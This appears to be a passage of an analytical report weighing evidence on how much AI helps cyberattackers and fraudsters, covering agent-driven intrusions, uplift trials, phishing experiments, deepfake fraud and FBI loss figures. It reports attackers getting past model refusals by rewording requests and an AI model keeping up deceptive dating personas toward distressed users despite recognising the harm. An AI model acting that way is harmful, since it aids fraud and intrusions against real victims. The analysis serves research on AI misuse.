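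Unit 42 also estimated that the agent had done hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems high, because a competent person with ordinary scripts could probably survey ten products and check 40 systems in a few days.

The same attacker had more success working manually. In separate operations using conventional methods, he or she took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems belonging to others. The most persistent effort, against a government body in Malaysia, was also manual, which suggests that the attacker took personal charge when a particular target mattered. One attacker's results cannot show that people are generally better than software at such attacks, especially as the manual operations exploited different flaws.

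Attackers in other cases also let software choose among many possible victims. In an August 2026 campaign against hundreds of organisations that used PaperCut, a print-management program, attackers had language models compile target lists, according to Information Age. The Changsha group gave its reconnaissance agents a set of industries, and the agents added new targets as they found them. A thief who will take anyone's passwords loses little by letting software choose the victims, whereas spies and hacktivists have more reason to choose for themselves because they care much more about who the victim is.

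Attackers have less reason to automate how they make money from an attack, because this stage involves fewer decisions and more depends on each one. An attack may involve thousands of commands but only one ransom demand, so automating the demand saves little time, and a bad demand could lose the attacker the whole payment. In 2025 Claude suggested ransom amounts to the extortionist who targeted 17 organisations, but no documented case shows software deciding without a person's approval whether to sell stolen data, publish it or demand money for it.

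## Whether AI gives unskilled attackers abilities they lacked

An AI agent that plans an attack and corrects its own mistakes could do the parts of the work that a beginner doesn't understand. Anthropic and the FBI think this already happens. Testing this means estimating uplift, which is hard because researchers can see what an attacker did with AI but not what the same person would have done without it.

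Suppose the two people extorting the furniture chain can't program, and a coding agent gets them the customer database. Without the agent, they might have looked up instructions with a search engine, bought a ready-made tool, paid an access broker for a working login or hired a hacker. The fair comparison is therefore

uplift = *P*(success with AI) − *P*(success with the best alternative)

Suppose the pair had a 30% chance of success with the agent and would have had a 25% chance with a bought login and a rented tool. The uplift is then only 5 percentage points, even though the agent did all the technical work. If no criminal would have sold them anything, the uplift could be close to 30 points, but the agent's logs would be the same in both cases.

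Logs are also ambiguous evidence of skill, because someone who asks a model to write a program may be unable to write it themselves or may only want to save time.

### Skill and risk among 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. They included only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to the ATT&CK catalogue, so the sample is not random even among the people Anthropic caught. They summarised each account's activity and identified the techniques mentioned in the summary. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories.

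Each observation records a use of Claude, whether or not it led to a successful attack. Some of the 67.3% of accounts used to develop malware may belong to people whose programs never ran on anyone else's computer.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds three parts: the threat the person appeared to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the damage they did or could have done. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts instead, because an attack fails if any essential ingredient is missing.

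The difference matters most when one part is zero. Imagine that each part gets a mark out of ten, and that an amateur playing with a coding agent accidentally produces a program that can spread from computer to computer. The marks might be 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for possible damage:

0 × 9 × 8 = 0, but 0 + 9 + 8 = 17

The marks are invented, but Guru and colleagues explain their choice with a similar case. They also wanted the score to register someone who has built working malware but has no known victim.

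Adding the parts of the score makes sense for a lab that has to decide which accounts to investigate first. It also lets a person score highly without breaking into anything, and Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores also cannot measure uplift, because the middle part counts what Claude supplied whether or not the person could have got it elsewhere. An expert and a beginner who obtained the same malware could receive the same mark for it.

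The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. Claude also improved during the year. A better model contributes more to any task, which could raise scores even if its users and the alternatives available to them stayed the same.

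The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, but the kinds of work changed a little. Looking up accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while building malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Better detection in general would not obviously produce that pattern, but it might if Anthropic had become better at spotting activity inside networks.

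Guru and colleagues took technical skill out of the risk score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now carries out work inside networks for people who could not have done it themselves.

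That may be true, but a weak correlation does not establish it. No comparable figure exists from before language models, when beginners could already use many techniques without understanding them. For example, a single purchased ransomware kit might use four techniques: hiding itself, switching off security software, searching for files and locking them.

The way accounts entered the study could also weaken the correlation. A beginner who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up would probably have left too little detail for Guru and colleagues to use. The beginners who remained had got Claude to do a lot, so they would look more like experts than beginners in general do.

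### Making malware and finding new flaws

The best example of someone using AI to make what they apparently could not have made alone is a ransomware seller in the United Kingdom, whom Anthropic described in August 2025 and labelled GTG-5004. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January of that year. The ransomware program cost $400, a full kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic judged the malware capable, and thought the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed the program when it broke, without Claude.

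Anthropic published the seller's advertisements but not the seller's requests to Claude, so readers have to trust its judgement of the seller's skill. Relying heavily on a model does not by itself show a lack of skill, because the same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. The seller presumably asked more basic questions than this developer did.

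Even if Anthropic is right about the seller, the customers may have gained little, because criminals could already rent ransomware from established gangs. Anthropic reported no victims and did not say how many copies the seller had sold. AI seems to have enabled someone who might otherwise have bought ransomware to make and sell it. That increases the number of people who can produce ransomware, but it matters to victims only if the new products are cheaper or better than existing ones, or reach buyers whom the gangs would have turned away.

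In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a criminal zero-day, an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It attracted a lot of attention because finding such a flaw takes rarer skills than assembling ransomware. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many systems require, in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. An attacker still needed a valid username and password to use it.

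Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had supported both the discovery of the flaw and the writing of the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. It based this on the script, which had long explanatory notes like those in a programming lesson, a textbook-like layout, and a severity rating that a model had apparently made up.

The clues are strong evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google based its case for AI involvement in the discovery partly on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had built in an exception that contradicted the tool's security rule. Scanners that look for crashes tend to miss mistakes like this, whereas a language model can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended. An experienced human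 reviewer can do the same, so the argument is suggestive but not conclusive.

Google called the attackers "prominent" cybercriminals who had joined forces to attack many targets at once, so they were not beginners. Fortune (2026) reported that Google disrupted the operation before it caused any damage, so nobody knows how well the exploit would have worked in practice. If Google is right about the discovery, the case is evidence that AI can extend what capable criminals can do, but it has little bearing on whether AI can replace their skill.

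### Breaking in without much skill

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who was much closer to a beginner. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker looked for login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, then tried commonly reused passwords on them. Amazon's security analysts saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

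Six hundred devices in 39 days is only about 15 a day, and scripts that try common passwords on thousands of login pages existed long before language models.

The attacker's next steps are better evidence of uplift. AI services wrote programs to sort the settings and passwords stored on the firewalls and to map the networks behind them. They also produced step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining systems. The attacker took full databases of login credentials from several organisations and tried to get into backup servers, a common preparation for ransomware.

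AWS found that when a network differed from the plan, the attacker could not fix a failed exploit or think of another approach, and usually moved on to an easier target. In notes, the attacker recorded closed connections and software that the owners had already updated, and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". AWS could read the notes because the attacker had left them on a publicly accessible server.

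AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium and argued that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. This is again an estimate of something nobody observed, but it has more support than usual because the notes show that the same person succeeded where the AI's instructions worked and failed where they did not.

The attacker's limits may have come partly from how he or she used AI. Unlike an agent, a plan written in advance can't respond to a closed connection. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes another attacker, documented by the research group OALABS, who left nearly everything to agents. He ran a stolen copy of Claude Code, along with OpenAI's Codex, on a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's files and passed them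 to OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions.

The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected the data. The sessions record breaches of at least 14 companies. For each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating what the data was worth, but OALABS found no evidence that the attacker made any money.

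OALABS thought the agent had supplied much of the technical ability that he "appeared to lack". He carelessly asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name, but that doesn't show he lacked technical skill. An expert with a good agent might also type short, vague instructions. It would help to know what he had managed before he had the agent. Even so, this is probably the strongest public case of AI doing what an attacker could not, because outside researchers had the full record of what he asked for and what the software did.

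### Trials with and without AI

An experiment can supply the missing half of the comparison by randomly giving AI to some people and not to others. The American research organisation RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading from the start of an attack to its end.

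AI made less difference than the cases above might suggest. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. The estimates of AI's effect were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain differences of that size.

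An invented example shows why 18 points can be inconclusive. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) ≈ 0.21

or 21 points either way. The true effect could then be anything from slightly negative to almost 40 points. A result like this would be a poor reason to conclude that AI doesn't help novices.

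Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most at the beginning of each chain. They suggest that AI taught people enough to get started, or encouraged them to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison also excludes people who did not finish, and AI may have affected who finished.

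The trial tested chatbots, and its results went out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the earlier trial, nearly everyone had failed the harder challenges after spending up to eight hours on them. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in mainly when a program got stuck.

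Novices without AI almost never completed the harder chains in the trial, while the agent in the follow-up completed them every time with hardly any help. A novice who can install the agent and keep it running could therefore match its results. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can now exploit many systems whose owners have not installed updates, or will be able to very soon.

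Real targets are harder in two ways. Each challenge was designed to have a solution, whereas a real network may have no way in that the attacker can find, as the FortiGate attacker's notes illustrate. The challenges also had no defenders to notice the attack and respond, which Sperisen and colleagues consider the main weakness of tests like theirs. One model also used progress that another model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

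Other comparisons are weaker. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one of its own researchers, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who attempted five contest tasks using an agentic framework and solved four. The study had no control group, and an engineer has an advantage over most beginners.

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest, had many more participants. About 73% of its 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of its 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the organiser, Hack The Box, stressed the benefit to the best teams, whose output was up to 4.1 times higher with AI, SecurityBrief UK reported.

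Both descriptions could be accurate. A weak team that solves one challenge instead of none greatly improves its solve rate, while a strong team can get through far more work. But teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and their ranks came from the contest itself rather than an earlier measure of skill. The figures therefore can't show whether beginners or experts gain more.

### What beginners could already buy

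RAND compared people who had AI with people who did not. But criminals without AI can still buy anything sold on criminal forums, and the best evidence about this alternative comes from forum members' posts to each other. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) selected 97,895 AI-related discussions, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts. They analysed about 3,200 closely and later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

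They found little sign that AI had helped beginners become hackers. Most forms of cybercrime already relied on ready-made scripts, and low-skilled members got more use from those than from asking a model for new ones. People who could already program found AI useful, mostly for ordinary tasks such as finding errors. One member said that without some knowledge of code, "you won't know what part of the code broke".

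Hughes and colleagues also found no significant evidence of beginners successfully using chatbots marketed to criminals. Sellers advertised these as models without safeguards, and forum members discussed them at length. The apparent developers of one that had received a lot of press attention admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

In January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, as ordinary software companies were doing. Beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of it. Many members who completed a project with AI could not make money from it. The attacker OALABS studied, who had data from 14 companies, may have had the same problem.

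Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only forums anyone can join, so their archive misses private groups and people who work alone. They also acknowledge that a person who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. But they argue that if AI were transforming the technical side of cybercrime, someone would be selling guides and tools for it, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable, although a market may take time to appear, and a beginner who can tell an agent what to do has less need of a guide.

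The findings of the forum study and the RAND follow-up can both be true because they use different baselines. An agent can be far better than an unaided novice and still offer little to someone who can download a working script. If so, uplift should be greatest where no such script is available, such as in attacks on a program that only one company uses. The 14 breaches may include examples of this, since Claude wrote exploits for the weaknesses it found, but standard tools might have worked against some of the same targets.

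Safeguards also affect how much a beginner can do with an agent. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that by late 2024 forum members were struggling to find jailbreaks for the main models that worked for more than a week. They concluded that even imperfect safeguards add enough trouble and cost to hold back large-scale misuse.

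In the OALABS case, Claude blocked the attacker only nine times in more than 1,000 sessions, and Codex blocked him once. He usually got what he wanted by rewording the request. Malicious requests are hard to identify because legitimate security testers ask for much the same things. OALABS argued that stricter refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to older or less restrictive models. Many of the people running ARTEX had already done so by choosing DeepSeek.

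## Whether AI has made fraud more effective

Fraud depends more on persuading people than on understanding networks, so AI could help a beginner commit fraud even if it did little to help them hack. Much of the work is writing messages, which language models do well. The evidence on fraud comes mainly from experiments that count how many people fall for a trick and from complaints by people who have lost money, rather than from logs and malware.

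AI could make fraud more effective in two ways. It could raise the success rate, so that more of the people a scammer contacts pay, or it could reduce the time and money each attempt takes, so that the scammer can contact more people. Journalists writing about AI fraud often don't say which they mean.

### From finding victims to passing identity checks

Spear phishing, or phishing written for one particular person, used to take too long to try on everyone, but AI can now research the targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that profiled its targets accurately in 88% of cases. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues looked up the email addresses of 7,741 employees of a German university online and found public information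 linked to about half of them. Their software then wrote personal emails to these people for less than three cents each.

Criminals can also use AI to analyse stolen data. In August 2025 Anthropic described a member of a Russian-speaking forum who used Claude to analyse the files that password-stealing malware copies from victims' computers. This produced a profile of each victim's interests, based on the websites they visited most.

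The best evidence on how scammers write to their victims comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations. In these operations, scammers build a relationship over weeks before recommending a fake investment. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and many of those were victims of trafficking. From late 2024 the interviewers asked about AI, and all 34 people they spoke to in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a reply, and used it to polish their drafts and translate them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French.

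OpenAI also found scammers using AI in similar ways. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a likely task scam from Cambodia. Task scams usually offer people simple online jobs, then ask them to pay before they can collect their earnings. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said that one Cambodian scam network was trying to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors rather than developing new methods based on AI.

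All but one of the 2026 cases look much the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian group, found after a tip from WhatsApp, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. The group used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations and write promotional material, according to Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026). The exception is a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls unusual because the scammers combined prompts typed by hand with an automated chatbot.

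AI could save the most labour in long conversations with victims. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust, mostly by text and from scripts. Yet no insider reported that AI had taken over the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

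Faked faces and voices can help scammers when a victim asks for proof of who they are. Most of the 34 insiders described short video calls in which software swapped the caller's face for the persona's. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes scammers who clone a relative's voice and pretend to be in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025.

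The last step is getting past identity checks, such as those a bank makes before it opens an account. Anthropic reported in 2025 that someone had used Claude to help build a service selling synthetic identities (false identities made to look like real people). But scammers also have a cheap alternative to AI. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers set up dating and social media profiles with bought identities for $70 to $100 each. In Britain, losses from identity fraud fell by 12% in 2025, to £54 million, according to FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* (2026). FICO sells fraud-detection software and credits British defences, but the fall is hard to reconcile with large numbers of successful AI forgeries.

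### Dating apps in which most of the people were AI

In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was using AI in a way the insiders had said was still too expensive. It ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic, which labelled the studio GTG-15001, found that Claude was playing about three-quarters of the people on the apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. That is an average of at most 94 messages per user, or nearly seven a day.

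Users got a limited number of messages and matches and had to pay for more. The studio also hired real people, mainly to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. Even these workers mostly chose from replies that another company's model had suggested. Other parts of the system invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

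Claude was unlikely to detect the fraud from a single conversation, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app and didn't mention payment. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or distress, and Claude still replied in character even though its reasoning identified the harm.

Anthropic doesn't say how much users lost or compare the AI personas with the hired workers, so the case can't show that AI was more persuasive. It does suggest that AI was good enough for the price. The studio could also tolerate more mistakes than a romance-baiting gang. If a persona says something odd, the studio loses the sale of a few more messages, whereas a gang may lose the chance to steal someone's life savings.

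### The Arup video call

The best-known deepfake payment fraud happened in Hong Kong in early 2024. A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or recording that imitates a real person. Hong Kong police said an employee in a multinational company's finance department received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing until the fraudsters arranged a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

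After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Police believed the fraudsters had made the fakes in advance from existing footage. The figures on the screen gave instructions but barely interacted with the employee.

In May 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the company defrauded and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. It said the fraud had not compromised its internal systems.

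The Arup case is better evidence than most that AI can raise the success rate of fraud, because the employee was suspicious of the written message until the video call persuaded them. The deepfake didn't need to hold a conversation, since an employee is unlikely to interrupt a chief financial officer who is giving orders. Calling the real officer on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

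The Arup case is a much less useful guide to how companies usually lose money this way. In this type of crime, which the FBI calls business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send a payment. American victims reported losing $3.05 billion to it in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of that, about 1%, which is little more than Arup lost in one fraud.

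### What the trials measured

Three trials compared AI with people directly.

| Trial | Participants | Test | Ordinary scam email | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Clicking a link | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | Clicking a link | About 4% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Installing an app | Not tested | 18% | 46% |

AI tied with the human in the first trial, lost in the second and won in the third. The humans differed a great deal between trials, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

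In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 trial, human experts wrote the emails for one group. A fourth group received AI emails that a person had helped with, and 56% clicked. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points either way. The trial was therefore too small to show that AI equalled the experts, though both did far better than the control emails. The control emails were existing scam emails from online databases, so part of the gap probably came from personalisation, which a human can also provide.

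The trial by Czybik and colleagues is much larger and more realistic. It sent 3,310 AI-personalised emails to staff at work over two weeks. Other staff received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message written by a person or a survey invitation written by AI. Who wrote the generic email made little difference, as 4.1% clicked on the human's and 3.7% on the AI's. Personalisation seemed to matter much more, and the researchers reported that it almost tripled the click rate.

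That overstates the effect somewhat. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who may differ from those with a public profile. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 600 people with profiles who also received a generic email. Their average click rate was roughly 5% for the human-written generic email and 7% for the AI-written one. Compared with these rates, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. The emails also used different pretexts, and some people may find a conference invitation more tempting than a password reset.

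More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. Among the third of staff with the longest profiles, only about 6% clicked on the personalised email, hardly more than on the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI wrote less specifically when it had a lot of material. They used small models that could run on their own equipment, and a more capable model might not have this problem.

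A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each email did more than twice as well as the AI, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails. But the researcher was far more expensive. At an invented wage of $30 an hour, seven minutes cost $3.50, so the cost of each click was

researcher: $3.50 ÷ 0.242 ≈ $14.50

AI: $0.03 ÷ 0.10 = $0.30

On these results, emails written by a person are still the better choice for a criminal who needs one particular executive to click, while AI is better for a criminal who will accept any victim.

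The click rates may not apply elsewhere. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, although this may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. For a fraud to succeed, the person who clicks must still enter a password or send money, and neither phishing trial measured that.

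Some studies measure only how people judge phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing samples, especially when the emails were well personalised. These ratings help explain why people might click, but people rating emails for a study are already paying more attention than they would at work.

### A week of conversation with a human and an AI

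Gressel and colleagues tested trust over a longer period. Their 22 participants agreed to chat by text with two partners every day for a week, without knowing that one was an AI agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and its software added typing delays and small mistakes. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people installed it for the AI and four for the human.

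Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener. This is plausible, because a model can respond to the details of every message and doesn't get bored.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) overstates the result by citing it as direct evidence that AI "already outperforms human operators" at building trust and getting people to comply. The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a real scammer would have months of experience. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may have preferred the productivity tool. With so few participants, a handful of different choices would have changed the result a lot.

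Nobody asked the participants for money either. They were asked to install a free app, which is a small favour for someone they had chatted with all week. A victim of romance-baiting has to transfer savings to a stranger, and the gangs did not trust junior workers with that stage, let alone software. The trial is better evidence about the trust-building stage, where the AI only had to match a tired worker following a script.

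### What the loss figures record

The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2% of the just over one million complaints it received and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

These figures depend on what victims noticed and reported. PPC Land describes them as covering schemes "referencing AI". The FBI thinks many victims do not realise that a scammer used AI, which would make the count too low. The count could also be too high in places, because someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised AI-powered trading might well mention AI even if a person wrote every message.

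AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. It would be easy to conclude that AI makes scams more lucrative, but most of the difference comes from the type of crime. Investment scams, which are expensive for victims whether or not they involve AI, made up 71% of the AI-related losses. The averages within each type point in different directions:

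| Type of fraud | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Technical support | $34,000 | $45,000 |

The FBI's breakdown by type also leaves out roughly 40% of the AI-related complaints, so even these averages are only a rough guide.

Total losses reported to the FBI show no obvious jump after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and have grown by between 21% and 33% a year since. The last two increases were the largest in dollars, so AI may have helped to sustain the growth, but losses were already growing very quickly without it.

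Published British fraud totals don't separate out cases involving AI. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, up 4%, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026), citing the banks' trade body, UK Finance. Payment Expert (2026) reports that losses from unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, fell by 5%. However, losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which scammers persuade victims to send the money themselves, rose by 19% to £576 million. Investment scams rose fastest, by 40%.

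The second trend is what one would expect if AI had made scammers more persuasive. Tennant says in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* (2026) that criminals' use of AI is driving much of the growth in fraud. But the rise in losses doesn't show what caused it, and excitement about investing could also increase losses to investment scams. According to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025), the number of push payment cases had fallen by 20% the year before, which UK Finance attributed to better detection and more cautious customers. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed were already using ChatGPT daily by the end of that year, so banks and customers were able to more than offset any effect AI had for a time.

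### A higher success rate or cheaper attempts?

Total losses can't settle which of the two explanations is right, because both lead to the same result. For a scammer with a fixed budget,

losses = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × success rate × average payment

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a fraud ring spends $1,000 a week sending false invoices to a furniture chain's customers, and each customer who is deceived pays $300.

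| | Cost per message | Messages | Success rate | Victims | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $1.00 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $3,000 |
| AI is more persuasive | $1.00 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $6,000 |
| AI is cheaper | $0.50 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | $6,000 |
| AI is much cheaper but less persuasive | $0.05 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | $30,000 |

The second and third rows would look identical in the FBI's figures, because those record victims and losses but not ignored messages. In the last row, losses rise tenfold even though AI is less persuasive than a person.

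The evidence that AI makes fraud attempts cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it persuades better than a capable person. Czybik and colleagues measured the saving directly, and the dating apps are an example of a business relying on it. OpenAI's description of scammers making their existing work more efficient is also consistent with a saving. The evidence for better persuasion consists mainly of one trial with 22 participants, and the largest trial found the opposite.

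However, most people who receive a scam email get a generic message, not one that a capable person has spent seven minutes on. AI did raise the success rate over generic messages in both phishing trials, because it made personalisation quick enough to use on everyone. The two explanations therefore overlap. For people who would otherwise have got a generic message, the scam has become more convincing, even if an expert could always have written it.

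Cheaper messages won't increase losses indefinitely. The fraud ring would eventually run out of customers to write to, and those who receive several false invoices a week might become harder to fool. AI-written messages also don't provide the bank accounts it needs to receive the money, and every extra payment gives a bank another chance to notice the fraud. Romance-baiting gangs are also limited while they rely on a few senior people to close each deal. If AI brings in ten times as many trusting victims, those people will have to choose among the victims, work faster, or let the software ask for the money.

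## How many attacks use AI and how much harm they do

The FBI can roughly estimate AI-related fraud because victims describe how someone deceived them. There is no equivalent estimate for computer break-ins, because victims usually see only what is missing or broken. The agencies that warn about AI-assisted attacks describe their number in phrases such as "numerous" and "a marked rise".

### Why nobody has a total

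An attack on the furniture chain would enter the statistics as an AI attack only if the company told someone about it and an investigator worked out that the attackers had used AI. Roughly,

recorded AI attacks = actual AI attacks × share reported × share recognised

Nobody knows what share of cyberattacks use AI, or how much of the total harm those attacks cause. Counts of attacks miss companies that never notice a theft, and may also miss those that quietly pay a ransom.

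Even when a victim reports an attack, it is difficult to recognise that AI was used. The Hacker News (2026), in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, points out that the ARTEX framework runs on the attacker's server, so investigators find no copy of it on the victim's machines. In the intrusions described in *ARTEX Intrusions*, analysts at the security company Huntress recognised the framework by its conspicuous activity, including more than 270 commands in an hour, and by labels it had left behind. An extortionist who asked a chatbot for one script and typed the remaining commands by hand would leave no such signs. The counts are therefore likely to overrepresent conspicuous frameworks relative to less visible uses of AI.

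Reports also differ in what they count as an AI-assisted attack. The pair attacking the furniture chain might use AI only to translate the ransom note, or have an agent carry out the whole break-in. Both are "AI-assisted", but only the second would fit CISA's alert, which covers frameworks that automate stages of an attack. The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper used the loosest definition, counting every attack by any gang thought to use AI.

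It matters just as much whether a count covers attempts or successful break-ins. The EU cybersecurity agency's figures on phishing and software flaws are an example. Multiplying each one's share of cases by the proportion that led to a confirmed intrusion gives:

phishing: 0.60 × 0.27 ≈ 16% of all cases

flaws: 0.213 × 0.70 ≈ 15% of all cases

Phishing was almost three times as common as the exploitation of flaws among all cases, but the two were nearly equally common among confirmed intrusions. AI could distort a count of attacks in the same way, because failed attempts take very little effort when attackers use frameworks.

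The AI labs can't supply the missing total because each sees only its own service and none sees privately run open-weight models. Adding the labs' figures wouldn't give an accurate total even for commercial models, because an attacker who used two of them, as the one in Mexico did, would be counted twice.

### CISA's "numerous" incidents

CISA's alert gives no figure for the "numerous" incidents and, as The Hacker News noted, does not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones. The alert is good evidence that attackers have used the frameworks against American government bodies and critical infrastructure, but it can't show how fast the number of incidents is growing, because CISA published no earlier figure for comparison.

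Greig reported the alert alongside recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA and the federal courts. He described these breaches as background to the alert and did not say that AI was involved in each of them, though readers could easily assume it was.

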